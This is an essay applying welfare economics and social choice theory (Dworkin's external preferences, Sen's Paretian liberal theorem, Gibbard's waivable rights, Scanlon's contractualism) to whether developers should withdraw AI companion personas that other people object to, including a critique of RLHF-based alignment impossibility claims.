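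Hart also suggested that the disinterested views of liberals had tipped the balance when England repealed its laws against homosexual relationships in 1967, and he asked whether counting those views had wronged anyone. Dworkin replied that the liberals were entitled to campaign and vote for what they thought just, and that their numbers made reform possible, but that the case for it would have been as strong if hardly any heterosexuals had wanted it. By this reasoning, developers who leave out the objectors' disapproval in the earlier example must also leave out the 600 units of support from people who will never use a companion but like adults to have the choice. Those people can still argue for their view.

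Hart's last complaint was that Dworkin had mistaken a question of liberty for one of equality. Hart said that under Dworkin's theory, a tyrant who had banned one religion could cure the wrong by banning them all. A developer could similarly answer a charge of unfairness to companion users by withdrawing every persona. Dworkin replied that a theory protecting only fundamental human interests would be unlikely to protect pornography, because it is implausible that losing it damages any important interest. The same could be said of losing a sarcastic chatbot, but less easily of losing a companion someone has talked to every night for two years.

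### Mixed motives

Dworkin himself doubted that preferences about other people's lives can be told apart from preferences about one's own. He considered people who object to erotic advertising in the street. Some may have preferences only about their own lives. They may just dislike the sight of it there, as a person can enjoy pink sunsets and not want pink houses, or feel that nakedness becomes less special to them if they see it on the way to the grocer. But he suspected that few objectors have such simple motives. Many detest themselves for looking, or hate to be reminded of what their neighbours are getting away with. And what a person wants their own attitude to sex to be is itself one of their moral opinions. He thought more information wouldn't help, because our vocabulary for motives is too coarse to separate them.

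The husband in the companion case wants his evenings with his wife back, but he may also find the companion shameful. An evening alone may hurt him more because she is spending it with the companion, so there may be no fact about how much of his loss is personal.

Dworkin preferred to let mixed preferences justify a restriction so long as it does no serious damage to the people it restricts, even in their own eyes. He thought the alternative, discarding all mixed preferences, would be unfair to people whose preferences include ambitions for their own lives. For pornography, he accepted special shopping districts, limits on indecent public advertising, and warning labels. Buyers would not be seriously harmed by having to travel as far as people do for diamonds or second-hand books. He would not have let the state forbid plain brown wrapping for mail orders, because the only purpose of that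 rule would be to embarrass the customers.

A developer following Dworkin's test could move the flirtatious persona from the front menu to a labelled setting, which would be only slightly less convenient for users. Withdrawing the persona altogether could be a serious loss, as it probably was for Li Linlin, the Chinese user who lost her AI boyfriend. The earlier calculation also favoured taking the companion off the menu over withdrawing it, but it required the developer to measure how strongly the objectors disapproved, while Dworkin's test requires the developer to judge only how much users would lose.

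Disapproval can also be counted indirectly, as harm to the user. Suppose that neighbours mock people who have AI companions, and that this makes each user 2 units worse off. The loss is real and the user's own, but it exists only because other people disapprove. The US Supreme Court considered a similar problem in *Palmore v. Sidoti* (1984), after a divorced mother lost custody of her child because she had married a man of another race. The Court held that the law must not give effect to private biases, even indirectly, as Chang recounts. On the same principle, a developer should not withdraw a companion to spare its users other people's contempt, and adults can decide for themselves whether the companion is worth the mockery.

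### Kind preferences

The sister's wish for the user to be happy is also an external preference. Harsanyi counted such wishes in 1977 but later stopped. Dworkin excluded them from the start. Many people find this the least attractive part of the theory, because it seems to require a developer to ignore love.

One good reason to leave these preferences out is that counting them gives more weight to people who have more friends. Suppose two users each gain 5 units from a companion. One has six friends, who each gain half a unit when she is happy, and the other has no friends. If the friends' pleasure counts, the first companion is worth 8 units and the second is worth 5, so a developer who could keep only one would take it away from the lonelier person. That is a perverse result for any product, especially one that appeals to lonely people. Ng likewise proposed ignoring concern for other people's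 welfare, to avoid "double or rather multiple counting" (quoted in Chang).

The sister's worry is still covered when her wish is left out, because any harm to the user is already counted in the user's own figure. Adding her distress would count that harm again and make its size depend on how many siblings the user has. If she is wrong about the harm, there is no loss to add. She may also have interests of her own, such as livelier company at dinner, and these still count because they are personal preferences.

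Dworkin's rule also applies to generosity in politics. It allows people to vote for welfare programmes, foreign aid or conservation out of a disinterested sense of fairness, but they cannot cite the number of people who want these things as part of the argument that they are just.

Harsanyi was wary of forcing help on people. In the 1992 paper he wrote that society may coerce people for their own good only when they would otherwise do themselves "utterly intolerable damage" or seriously hurt bystanders. But he thought people were generally free to refuse to help others. In his view, he had no right to stop an alcoholic from drinking, but he didn't have to buy him another drink. When a developer withdraws a companion because it believes the sister, it is doing something more like refusing to buy the drink, at least while the user can find a similar companion elsewhere.

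According to Chang, the economist Peter Hammond suggested counting self-interested preferences and "good" preferences about other people. That would include the sister's wish and exclude malice, but somebody has to decide which preferences are good, and the man in another city will say that his preference is good.

Chang firmly rejects one of Dworkin's exclusions. In 1977 Dworkin wanted to ignore even a person's wish to consume less so that others could have more, because that wish depends on a political or moral view. Chang replies that officials would then have to treat an environmentalist's pleasure in recycling as a distortion, and welcome any policy that reduced it. Kaplow and Shavell give the further example of an opera singer who would not perform for the money alone but does so because she enjoys pleasing an audience. They say that under Dworkin's theory she should not be allowed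 to sing.

Chang's version is more sensible. Suppose a user tells her chatbot, for religious reasons, never to flirt with her. Her preference rests on a moral conviction, but it is about her own conversations, so the developer should count it in full. If the same conviction leads her to demand that nobody's chatbot flirt, the developer should leave that demand out.

### Russell's filter for machines

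In his lecture slides *Provably Beneficial AI*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes a filter of this kind for AI. He wants machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences, which they learn from human behaviour. Because people can be nasty, he would have the machine "zero out negative-altruism preferences", such as sadism, pride and envy. These preferences put a negative weight on another person's well-being, where altruism puts a positive one, so someone who has them is better off when another person is worse off.

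Whether this covers plain disapproval is easier to see in symbols. Write an onlooker's well-being as

U = P + aW − dC

Here P is everything that concerns the onlooker's own life, W is the user's well-being, and a is the weight the onlooker puts on W. C is 1 if the user has the companion and 0 if she doesn't, and d measures how much the onlooker disapproves of it.

Russell's rule sets a to zero whenever it is negative but leaves d unchanged. If the companion adds 5 units to the user's well-being, an envious man with a = −0.1 and d = 0 loses 0.5, and the rule removes that loss. The man in another city, with a = 0 and d = 0.1, still loses 0.1 under the rule.

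The two men would also react differently if the user gave up the companion and became just as happy by taking up pottery. The envious man would mind as much as before, but the man in another city would no longer object. He never wanted her to suffer or to be his inferior, so a machine that followed Russell's rule would still count his disapproval of the companion.

Baker proposed a somewhat wider filter, which would exclude external preferences only when they deny people's equal worth. It might not exclude the objection of the man in another city either. The legal scholar Larry Alexander observed, in a passage that Chang cites, that someone can believe that only heterosexual relationships are morally proper without thinking that anyone has less moral worth than anyone else. Similarly, the man may regard the user as his equal in every way. To exclude his objection, the filter has to cover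 preferences about how other people live, whatever the attitude behind them.

Even the narrow filter would be hard to apply to what people do. An envious man and a disapproving one may sign the same petition, so Russell's machine would have to find out how each of them felt about the pottery. It could also exclude too much. Someone who can't afford a paid companion may envy those who can and also have a fair complaint about access. If the machine classed the whole complaint as envy, it would ignore the fair part.

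### The companion case under each rule

In the earlier case, 100 users gained 5 units each and 10,000 objectors lost 0.1 each. To compare the filters, suppose 7,000 of the objectors simply disapprove, 1,500 worry about the users, and 1,000 are envious or malicious. The other 500 object for their own sakes, because someone they live with now has less time for them.

| Rule | Objectors' losses that count | Users' 500 minus those losses | Result |
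|---|---|---|---|
| Count every preference | 1,000 | −500 | Withdraw |
| Leave out malice and envy (Harsanyi in 1977, Russell) | 900 | −400 | Withdraw |
| Leave out only moral and political views | 300 | 200 | Keep |
| Count personal and kind preferences (Hammond) | 200 | 300 | Keep |
| Leave out all external preferences (Dworkin, Harsanyi later) | 50 | 450 | Keep |

The third rule follows if the only reason to exclude a preference is that it expresses a rival theory of how people should live. It excludes objections based on disapproval but counts those based on malice, as long as the malice doesn't rest on such a theory.

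Removing malice and envy alone barely affects the total. Under that rule, the developer would keep the companion only if more than half of the 10,000 were envious or malicious. The outcome depends on whether the 7,000 disapprovers count. Kind objections matter much less with these figures, because under Hammond's rule the developer would withdraw the companion only if more than 4,500 of the objectors were worried about the users.

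The smallest figure, a tenth of a unit, needs the most careful checking, because it is very little for someone who has lost the company of a husband or wife. If each of the 500 people who object for their own sakes lost 2 units, their losses alone would total 1,000, and a developer who ignored every external preference would still withdraw the companion.

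## Sen's theorem: when free choice and unanimous preference conflict

A developer who finds none of these filters convincing could instead let each user choose the AI's persona and ignore other people's wishes about it, kind or hostile. Most people who like this idea of a protected sphere would also say that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, the developer should choose the one they prefer. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that no rule can always protect individual choices like this and also follow unanimous preferences.

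*The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) starts from a familiar complaint about majority voting, that it could let your neighbours decide the colour of your walls. Chang notes that the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cited Sen's work on the problem as one reason for awarding him the 1998 Nobel Prize in economics.

### The theorem and its proof

Sen asks for a rule that ranks outcomes and meets three conditions:

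- *Unrestricted preferences.* The rule works whatever people's rankings are, so long as each person's own ranking is consistent.
- *The weak Pareto principle.* If everyone prefers one outcome to another, it ranks higher.
- *Minimal liberalism.* At least two people each settle at least one pair of outcomes. If such a person prefers *x* to *y*, then *x* ranks higher, and if they prefer *y* to *x*, then *y* does, whatever anybody else thinks.

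The ranking must also not be circular, because every outcome would then be worse than some other, leaving the developer no best outcome to choose.

Minimal liberalism is a very weak demand. A real liberal would want everyone to settle every matter private to them, but Sen asks only that two people each settle one pair of options. Assuming less makes the theorem's conclusion harder to avoid. *Aggregation*, a Stanford textbook chapter, gives every individual a pair, which is more than the proof needs.

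Sen's example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. We can replace the book with a flirtatious persona and assume for now that the developer has a single trial place, so at most one of them can use it. The possible outcomes are that nobody uses the persona, Prude uses it, or Lewd uses it.

Prude thinks flirting with software is degrading. She would prefer that nobody do it, but she would rather put up with it herself than think of Lewd enjoying it, so she ranks the outcomes nobody, Prude, Lewd. Lewd would like the companion, but he would enjoy the thought of Prude being flirted with even more, so he ranks them Prude, Lewd, nobody.

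1. "Nobody" and "Prude" differ only in whether Prude uses the persona, so she settles that pair. "Nobody" ranks above "Prude".
2. "Nobody" and "Lewd" differ only in whether Lewd uses it, so he settles that pair. "Lewd" ranks above "nobody".
3. Both of them prefer "Prude" to "Lewd". By the Pareto principle, "Prude" ranks above "Lewd".

So "Lewd" beats "nobody", which beats "Prude", which beats "Lewd". Whatever the developer does, it should have done something else.

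The conflict can arise even when the two people's pairs share no outcome. Suppose one person decides between *x* and *y* and prefers *x*, while another decides between *z* and *w* and prefers *z*. If everyone also prefers *y* to *z* and *w* to *x*, the circle runs *x*, *y*, *z*, *w* and back to *x*. Each person's ranking can still be consistent. The first might rank the outcomes *w*, *x*, *y*, *z* from best to worst, and the second *y*, *z*, *w*, *x*.

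The Pareto principle and liberal rights can conflict even though they never rank the same pair of outcomes in opposite ways. They apply to different pairs, and the resulting rankings are inconsistent only when combined. The economist D.K. Osborne argued that the two cannot conflict, because the Pareto principle applies only when everybody agrees and liberal rights matter only when people disagree. Chang recounts that Sen called this argument a logical error.

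Saari and Petron (2019), in *Negative Externalities and Sen's Liberalism Theorem*, trace the circle to information that the rule doesn't use. The rule uses Prude's ranking of "nobody" against "Prude" and of "Prude" against "Lewd", but not her ranking of "nobody" against "Lewd", because Lewd settles that pair. If she instead preferred "Lewd" to "nobody", her preferences would be circular, but the rule's inputs would be the same. The same is true of Lewd, whose ranking of "nobody" against "Prude" isn't used. The rule therefore gives the same result whether the two people's preferences are consistent or circular, and Saari and Petron think it is no surprise that the result is circular.

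### How much people have to mind

Now suppose Prude and Lewd each care only about their own persona. Prude doesn't want the companion, so she likes "nobody" and "Lewd" equally and puts "Prude" last. Lewd wants it, so he puts "Lewd" first. They no longer both prefer "Prude" to "Lewd", so the third step of the proof fails. "Lewd" is the best outcome, and neither of them has a complaint.

This holds for any number of people. If everyone cares only about their own persona and each gets the one they like best, no other outcome is better for anyone.

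The conflict doesn't return as soon as people care a little about each other, either. Software can be copied, so we can drop the limit of one trial place and let both Prude and Lewd use the persona if they like. Suppose Prude loses 1 unit if she uses it and 2 if Lewd does, while Lewd gains 1 unit if he uses it and 2 if Prude does. If Prude starts at 3 and Lewd at 0, the scores are as follows.

| Outcome | Prude | Lewd | Total |
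|---|---|---|---|
| Neither uses it | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Only Prude uses it | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Only Lewd uses it | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both use it | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Prude is 1 unit better off without the flirtatious persona whatever Lewd does, and Lewd is 1 unit better off with it whatever Prude does. If each chooses freely, only Lewd uses it, but both would prefer that only Prude did. The free choice has the lowest total in the table. A developer who added up every preference and chose the outcome with the highest total would give the persona only to Prude, who doesn't want it.

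This has the structure of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard game theory example in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. Saari and Petron credit the connection to a 1975 paper by Ben Fine.

In a case like this one, free choice and unanimous preference conflict only if both people have meddlesome preferences, meaning that each cares more about the other's choice than about their own. Write *s* for a person's stake in their own persona and *e* for their stake in the other person's. Prude prefers "only Prude" to "only Lewd" if her *e* is larger than her *s*, and the same condition holds for Lewd. If either had a stake of half a unit in the other's persona, instead of 2, no unanimous preference would conflict with free choice.

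*Aggregation* calls any preference about outcomes that affect other people "nosy". Its examples include wanting to protect others from harmful choices, wanting them to be treated fairly, and not wanting them to see instructions for building a bomb. But someone who doesn't want a neighbour to read those instructions may mainly want to avoid being blown up, which is a preference about their own life. A developer who treated all nosy preferences alike would class this ordinary safety concern with Prude's distaste.

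The case of the man in another city doesn't produce Sen's conflict. The woman wants to keep her companion and he wants it gone, so they share no preference, and she has no wishes about his persona that could give them one. The theorem still means that a company can't guarantee both that it will always do what everyone prefers and that at least two of its users will always have the last word on some choice of their own, unless it knows something about what its users want.

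### Preferences that people don't want counted

Sen concluded that the Pareto principle is unacceptable as a universal rule. On this view, it can be right to let Lewd have the companion even though both would prefer the reverse, because their agreement rests on wishes about each other's lives.

Sen's 1976 essay, *Liberty, Unanimity and Rights*, describes a gentler way out. Someone can have a preference and still not want it to count. Lewd might admit that he would love to see Prude squirm but think that this is no reason to make her do it. If he wants the developer to count only his preference about his own persona, the preferences that count are no longer unanimous. The Pareto principle, applied to those preferences alone, doesn't rank "only Prude" above "only Lewd".

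Only one of them needs to take this attitude. Chang points out that this person doesn't even have to be consistently liberal, because a different liberal could break the unanimity in each case. Among millions of users, as with Chang's waivers, there will nearly always be such a person, so the two principles will rarely conflict.

Chang also considers whether the liberal could be an outsider, with no persona at stake. The outsider's wish to let Prude and Lewd choose for themselves is also an external preference. If Prude's and Lewd's wishes about each other count, it is hard to say why his should not, even though it may look like meddling in an arrangement they both want. His opposition means that unanimity no longer requires the arrangement, but it doesn't forbid it.

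Sen thought part of the conflict would remain. If "preference" means what makes people happier, rather than what they would choose on reflection, then Prude and Lewd might both be happier with the exchange that Lewd refuses on principle. Chang doesn't find this disturbing, because Lewd is entitled to give up some happiness for his principles, and others can respect that without feeling that anyone has been wronged.

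In practice, a developer could ask two questions where surveys usually ask one. The first is whether people dislike the idea of others having flirtatious companions, and the second is whether they want the company to act on that dislike. Some people would answer yes to the first and no to the second. The man in another city might be one of them, though he might equally say that he objects because he wants something done. The proposal depends on people's restraint, and Sen seems to have accepted this. Saari and Petron quote his 1970 remark that the ultimate guarantee of liberty may lie in people having values that respect each other's choices, rather than in rules for social choice.

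### Screening out meddlesome preferences

In 1975, the mathematician Julian Blau found that a ranking can be enough to detect meddlesome preferences, without measuring how strongly people feel. Of the three original outcomes, Prude most prefers that nobody reads the book, then that she reads it, then that Lewd reads it. Her own choice is between her first and second outcomes, while Lewd's choice is between her first and third. The gap between first and third includes the gap between first and second, so she must care more about his choice than about her own. Lewd's ranking has the same feature.

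A developer that found such a pair could stop counting their wishes about each other, which would leave both free to choose. Or it could suspend their rights, on the ground that people who won't respect others' choices can't insist on their own. The second response would give the companion to Prude alone. This would oddly reward meddling, since Lewd's wish to embarrass her would decide what happens to her.

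The test also works much less well for large groups. In the earlier case, 1,001 people each slightly dislike everyone else's persona. Nobody is meddlesome towards anyone in particular, because each person cares far more about their own persona than about any other. But the small dislikes add up, so everyone would prefer a world with no personas, while free choice gives everyone a persona. Sen's conflict therefore occurs even though the test finds no meddlers.

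Saari and Petron propose a different screen, which covers any number of people. In their terms, a choice imposes a "strong negative externality" on someone who prefers the opposite and ranks at least one other outcome in between. Prude's refusal of the companion does this to Lewd, because he ranks "Lewd" between "Prude" and "nobody", and his use of it does the same to her. They prove that each person in a circle of Sen's kind suffers at least one such externality, and that the circles disappear if people may settle a matter only when doing so imposes no strong externality on anyone else.

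They compare their rule to noise laws, under which people can play music until somebody complains. Complaining takes effort, so those who do it probably mind a good deal. They also note that the colour of a shirt is normally the wearer's own business, but may not be in a city where it signals support for a gang.

Applied to personas, this rule would let one stranger with a strong enough objection suspend the woman's right to her companion, and complaining about a chatbot takes less effort than getting the police to visit a noisy party. The rule's measure of strength is also a poor one for a developer, because it counts the outcomes ranked between two others. If the company adds personas to the menu, more outcomes may fall in between, and a mild objection can then count as strong even though nobody's feelings have changed.

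Sen had already answered a more extreme version of this idea in a 1971 reply to critics, also titled *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*. If people are free to make only the choices that nobody opposes, liberalism requires nothing beyond the Pareto principle. A right is useful only when somebody would like to override it. Saari and Petron's rule protects choices that others mildly oppose, but not in the cases where a user would most need protection.

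### Rights that people can trade away

Chang's waivable rights come from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who proposed them in 1974 as an answer to Sen. If Prude insists on her right not to use the persona, Lewd can insist on his right to use it, and with a single trial place she ends up with her worst outcome. She does better to waive her right and use the persona herself, which Lewd also prefers. Her waiver breaks the cycle and preserves both the Pareto principle and a kind of liberalism.

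When copies are unlimited, Lewd must also give something up by promising not to use the persona. Otherwise, Prude would put up with the companion and get nothing in return.

Sen complained that in Gibbard's system "the axe" always falls on personal rights and never on the Pareto principle. Chang replies, as to Kaplow and Shavell, that nobody loses a right without wanting to. Prude's wish about Lewd overrides her wish about herself because it matters more to her, and a developer who forbade the exchange would be protecting her from her own priorities. The philosopher Brian Barry thought the protected sphere should keep out unwanted interference but not stop people from trading. Sen later agreed that such rights should in general be open to exchange, but he doubted that many people would want to make the exchange if they attach some importance to minding their own business.

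Prude and Lewd would find their bargain hard to enforce. Once Lewd has agreed to stay away from the persona, Prude gains by quietly closing the app. Sen made the same point about the book, which Lewd can give to Prude but can't make her read. A bargain about a chatbot is even harder to enforce, because Prude could open a conversation every evening and not look at it, and Lewd could get a companion from another company. The developer could lock Lewd's account at his request, but it could hardly show him Prude's conversations to prove that she was keeping her side of the bargain.

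Repetition may help. Saari and Petron suggest tit-for-tat, in which each person keeps the bargain as long as the other kept it last time. With the scores in the table above, someone who cheats tonight and returns to the bargain tomorrow gains 1 unit tonight and loses 2 tomorrow, when the other person retaliates. Cheating benefits only someone who cares less than half as much about tomorrow as about tonight. But tit-for-tat requires each person to see what the other did. This might work for a couple in one flat. The husband in the companion case could offer to give up his evening games if his wife gives up her companion, and each would soon notice if the other went back. The man in another city can't make such a deal with a woman he has never met.

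Chang regards all this as a practical difficulty that doesn't affect the moral question, because a bargain can be desirable even if nobody can enforce it. This is a fair answer to Sen, but a developer needs to know what to do when the bargain fails, and it would be a mistake to impose the terms it thinks people would have agreed to. Until Prude agrees, the company has only its estimate of her wishes. If it acts on a wrong estimate, it forces a companion on someone who finds it degrading.

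Trading could in principle also settle the earlier case of 100 users who gain 5 units each and 10,000 objectors who lose 0.1 each. If each objector paid 0.07 units of something that everyone values equally, the company could give every user 7 units for giving up the companion, and all 10,100 people would be better off. Under Gibbard's approach the withdrawal would then be fine because the users would have accepted it, whereas under the plain sum they would lose their companions and get nothing in return.

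In practice the fund would probably never fill up. Each objector benefits from the withdrawal whether or not he pays, and one person's 0.07 makes no difference to whether it happens. If the fund did fill up, people who had never wanted a companion would start using one to be paid to stop. Chang cites work by Edi Karni showing that cheaters can manipulate Gibbard's scheme. Still, the scheme gives a useful test of fairness. If objectors would never pay enough to get the users' consent, they are asking the developer to take something from the users that the objectors themselves wouldn't buy.

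### When rights clash with each other

Gibbard also found that dropping the Pareto principle isn't always enough. Suppose each person decides between any two outcomes that differ only in their own persona. This is a stronger condition than Sen's minimal one, but it is close to what most people mean by a free choice. Ana and Bo each choose between ChatGPT's Friendly and Cynical styles. Ana wants the same style as Bo, but Bo wants a different one.

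- If both have Friendly, Bo would rather have Cynical, and it is his right to settle that.
- If Ana has Friendly and Bo has Cynical, Ana would rather have Cynical too.
- If both have Cynical, Bo would rather have Friendly.
- If Ana has Cynical and Bo has Friendly, Ana would rather have Friendly, and they are back at the start.

Each of the four outcomes violates somebody's right, even without the requirement to respect unanimous preferences. Ana and Bo each have preferences about their own style that depend on the other's style, but neither wants to control the other.

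Dougherty and Edward (2022), in *The effect of unconditional preferences on Sen's paradox*, define a kind of "unconditional" preference that prevents such circles when the Pareto principle is absent. In the example, it would be enough for Ana to prefer Cynical whatever persona Bo had. Many choices of persona are probably like this, since people usually don't know what style a friend uses. Preferences are more likely to depend on what others have in a school class where everyone has the same fashionable companion and some pupils hate sharing it.

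Probably no one's rights are in danger here. Ana and Bo can change their settings whenever they like. At worst they will keep changing them, and if one gives up, that person is disappointed but hasn't lost any freedom.

### Rights as limits on what others can decide

This reaction is close to Robert Nozick's answer to Sen. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick argued that rights don't rank outcomes. People fix some features of the world by exercising their rights, and can then choose collectively among the remaining possibilities. Once Prude has chosen to have no companion and Lewd has chosen to have one, the developer has nothing left to decide, so no ranking can go in a circle.

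Later economists worked this out with game forms. A game form lists the actions open to each person and the outcome of each combination of actions, but not people's preferences. *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics* (Pattanaik and Xu, 2006) contrasts this approach with Sen's. For Sen, a person has a right only if, for some pair of outcomes, society must not choose the one the person likes less when the other is available. For Nozick and the economists who followed him, a right concerns what the person may do and what others may not do to them.

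Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992) argued that Sen's definition often fails to match our ordinary idea of a right. Suppose, for example, that Ana and Bo choose at the same time. Ana picks Friendly because she expects Bo to pick it, but he picks Cynical. She would have preferred Cynical for both, which differs from the actual outcome only in her own style. By Sen's definition, society has violated her right, even though she was free to pick either style and only guessed wrong about Bo's choice.

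The game-form view fits software well because OpenAI can protect users' freedom to choose just by letting them pick a personality and not interfering. It doesn't need to find out who wants which personality, who objects or how strongly, so it doesn't have to decide whose preferences are meddlesome.

It doesn't make everybody's preferences irrelevant, though. If Prude and Lewd simply choose for themselves, only Lewd has the companion, and both would still prefer that only Prude had it. Sen's conflict now arises from how people play the game. In a survey of this research, Yoshihara (2005) concludes that some game forms satisfy plausible liberal criteria and also lead to outcomes that can't be improved for everybody. A simple one here would add a button that let Prude offer to use the companion if Lewd agreed not to, with both bound once Lewd accepted. Prude would make the offer and Lewd would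 accept it, but somebody would have to make the agreement binding, which is the same difficulty that Gibbard's bargain had.

The view also doesn't settle what should be on offer. Pattanaik and Xu use the philosopher Joel Feinberg's distinction between negative rights, which require others not to do certain things, and positive rights, which require others to provide something. If the woman with the flirtatious companion has only a negative right, nobody may punish her for using the companion or break into her account to delete it, but the company can still decide not to make companions. Sen's definition sounds more demanding, because "society" must not choose the outcome in which she goes without the companion whenever the outcome in which she has it is possible, and that may require someone to supply it. A follower of Nozick would probably add that the company has rights too, including the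 right to decide what it sells.

So a developer that gives users the final say among the personas it offers must still decide, on some other ground, which ones to offer. *Constitutional and Liberal Rights* (1996) suggests one approach, in which the members of a community agree on a list of protected actions before any dispute arises. The paper finds that such rights can still produce a paradox like Sen's, but that if the community chose the list well, the paradox will be rare and do little harm when it occurs. For personas, that would favour protecting choices that most people care about much more for themselves than for others, such as whether an assistant is terse or chatty. Unlike a rule that protects only unopposed choices, this approach would still protect them in the unusual case where someone objected.

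People may also disagree about whether a choice is private. Lewd would say he is talking to an app in his bedroom, while Prude might say Lewd is helping to make simulated romance normal. According to the science blog Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has generalised Sen's theorem to people who understand the same events differently. Chung proved that individual rights and the Pareto principle can still conflict in such cases, although some had hoped that the diversity of perspectives would make the conflict less severe.

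### Human feedback and the shared model

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) applies the theorem to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its replies. Mishra concludes that a democratic version of RLHF can't build in the private ethical preferences of more than one rater, and that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible". He recommends that developers make models for particular groups of users instead.

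Mishra's example has two raters and three statements about a political party: that it is fascist, that it is not fascist, and that its agenda is too complicated for either label. Rater A dislikes the party but would rather stay neutral than reveal this. From most to least preferred, A ranks the statements "complicated", "fascist", "not fascist", and Rater B ranks them "not fascist", "complicated", "fascist". Mishra lets A choose between "complicated" and "fascist" and B choose between "not fascist" and "complicated", and says that the result conflicts with the Pareto principle.

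The example doesn't reproduce Sen's case. A's choice puts "complicated" above "fascist", and B's puts "not fascist" above "complicated". Together, these choices rank "not fascist" first, "complicated" second and "fascist" last. The two raters agree only that "complicated" is better than "fascist", which fits this ranking, so there is no circle. To reproduce Sen's case, B would have to rank "fascist" first, "not fascist" second and "complicated" last. Both raters would then prefer "fascist" to "not fascist", which would create a circle. But B is supposed to feel strongly that the party is not fascist, so B's ranking would make no sense.

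The slip doesn't affect Sen's theorem, which applies to any rule that meets its conditions, including one for training AI. The harder problem for Mishra is whether the raters should have rights over these statements at all. He explains that a protected pair of outcomes should differ only in features that are private to one person. What a shared model tells everyone about a political party isn't private to rater A, even if A's opinion of the party is. If A decides what the model says, that decision also applies to B and millions of other people. The formal proof doesn't require the protected pairs to be private, so it produces a contradiction from any pairs people are given rights over, but liberals have no reason to grant those rights over matters that aren't private.

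Another of Mishra's examples comes closer. A student using a chatbot in class would prefer not to encounter language she considers racist. If her preference is only about her own conversations, it is a private matter in Sen's sense, and she could decide it with a personal setting. But if the whole class shares one assistant, her preference would also determine what her classmates read.

Mishra also draws too strong a conclusion when he writes that any model trained in this way will be misaligned with every user in some respect. Sen proved that no rule succeeds for every possible set of preferences, but a rule may still succeed for the preferences people actually have. If people care only about their own conversations, there is no conflict. A single model probably will disappoint most of its users in some way, but we can conclude that without Sen's theorem, because users want different things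 from it.

*Aggregation* makes a similar leap when it illustrates the paradox in content moderation with one user who wants free expression and another who wants a safe environment. These users simply disagree, but Sen's conflict requires that their freedom would prevent something they both want.

The same chapter shows that direct preference optimisation, a common way of training on pairs of replies, favours replies roughly according to their Borda scores, under assumptions that the chapter says often fail in practice. In a Borda count, each outcome earns a point from a person for every outcome that this person ranks below it. The count accepts any rankings and obeys the Pareto principle, so by Sen's theorem it can't protect two people's choices. Applied to the three original outcomes, it gives "Prude" 3 points, "nobody" 2 and "Lewd" 1, so Prude gets the companion. Developers are unlikely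 to do exactly this, because raters normally compare replies, not who should have which persona. But a method can be good at combining everyone's preferences without treating preferences about another person's conversations any differently.

How much this matters depends on whether people share one persona or each have their own. If a developer had to give everyone the same character, flirtatious or not, no two outcomes would differ only in Prude's conversations. Letting Prude decide would mean letting her decide for Lewd too, and if both had the right to decide, their decisions would contradict each other. Neither would have a protected sphere to defend, and the developer would face an ordinary collective decision in which somebody loses.

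Separate personas give people private choices, but Prude can still mind what Lewd does with his, so Sen's conflict becomes possible. Mishra's proposal of a family of models would make the choice only partly private, since people in one group would still share a model. People outside the group could also still object to it. Training a model on each user's own feedback would make the choice more private, but others could still object.

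Most current products combine the two. ChatGPT, for example, lets each user choose a style but applies common safety rules to everyone. Lewd can decide which of the permitted personas he talks to without deciding anything for Prude. But if he asks the developer to permit a new persona, the change would apply to her account too, even if she never uses that persona.

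## Counting the reasons behind an objection instead of the objection itself

Suppose 10,000 people sign a petition saying that flirtatious companions make their users lonelier. Their claim gives the developer a good reason to act only if it is true, and in that case the reason existed before anybody signed. On this view, an objection matters only through the claim it expresses, so the developer has to find out whether the claim is true and how serious the problem would be.

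Counting the reasons behind an objection can lead to different results from the filters described earlier. Dworkin would leave out the sister's wish, but it is worth checking whether the companion is harming the user, as she claims. He would count the husband's wish for company, but wanting to spend evenings with someone doesn't give a person a good claim to their time.

### What people could reasonably reject

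The best-known theory of this kind is the philosopher T.M. Scanlon's contractualism. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains, Scanlon held in 1998 that an act is wrong if it breaks any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To reject a principle, a person needs a reason of their own and must compare it with other people's reasons. The rejection is unreasonable if every alternative would put a heavier burden on somebody else.

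Scanlon's original test compared complaints one at a time. Someone who objected to the principle that developers may offer flirtatious companions to adults would have to set his loss of 0.1 units, from the earlier example, against a user's loss of 5. He therefore could not reasonably reject the principle. Another million objectors would change nothing, because none of them would have a stronger complaint than his.

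The test had an awkward result in rescue cases. Suppose a rescuer can reach only one of two rocks before the tide covers them, with three people on one and four on the other. Comparing people one at a time gives the rescuer no reason to save the four rather than the three. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, calls the ban on counting numbers a mistake and lets them matter in a limited way. One of the four can reject a principle that permits the rescuer to save the three. His reason is his own life, and the lives of the three count against saving him. But going to his rock would also save his three companions, whose lives balance those of the other three without making his own reason any stronger.

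Scanlon still thinks that some interests are irrelevant to some decisions, however many people share them. In his example, a technician is in great pain in a television company's transmitter room while a large audience watches a match. The viewers' enjoyment is irrelevant to whether the company should switch off the transmitter to help him, but relevant to when it schedules routine maintenance. Similarly, distaste for AI romance might be relevant to whether a company advertises its AI companions on posters outside a school, but not to whether a woman may talk to hers at home.

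The revised test doesn't settle every case. Suppose the 500 people who live with a companion user each lose 2 units. Their losses are probably relevant, so their number matters under the revised test, as it didn't under the original. The answer then depends on how many losses of 2 balance a loss of 5, and Scanlon says he knows of no satisfactory general account of when many smaller burdens outweigh a few larger ones.

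### What each objector can claim

Scanlon counts only personal reasons, which come from how a principle would affect the life of the person who has them. The companion affects the man in another city only because he minds it. On the other side, people have strong reasons to want the assurance that others will leave certain parts of their lives alone, which Scanlon, following Mill, calls security. Scanlon gives privacy as one example. If strangers' disapproval could decide what people may say in private, everyone would lose that assurance, including the man, who probably has some habit that someone else finds degrading.

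The husband has a personal reason. But a principle against anything that takes up a spouse's evenings would also rule out novels and marathon training, and he presumably wants some evenings to himself. His complaint is mainly one to raise with his wife. It would become a complaint about the developer if the company had designed the companion to keep her talking longer than she wanted.

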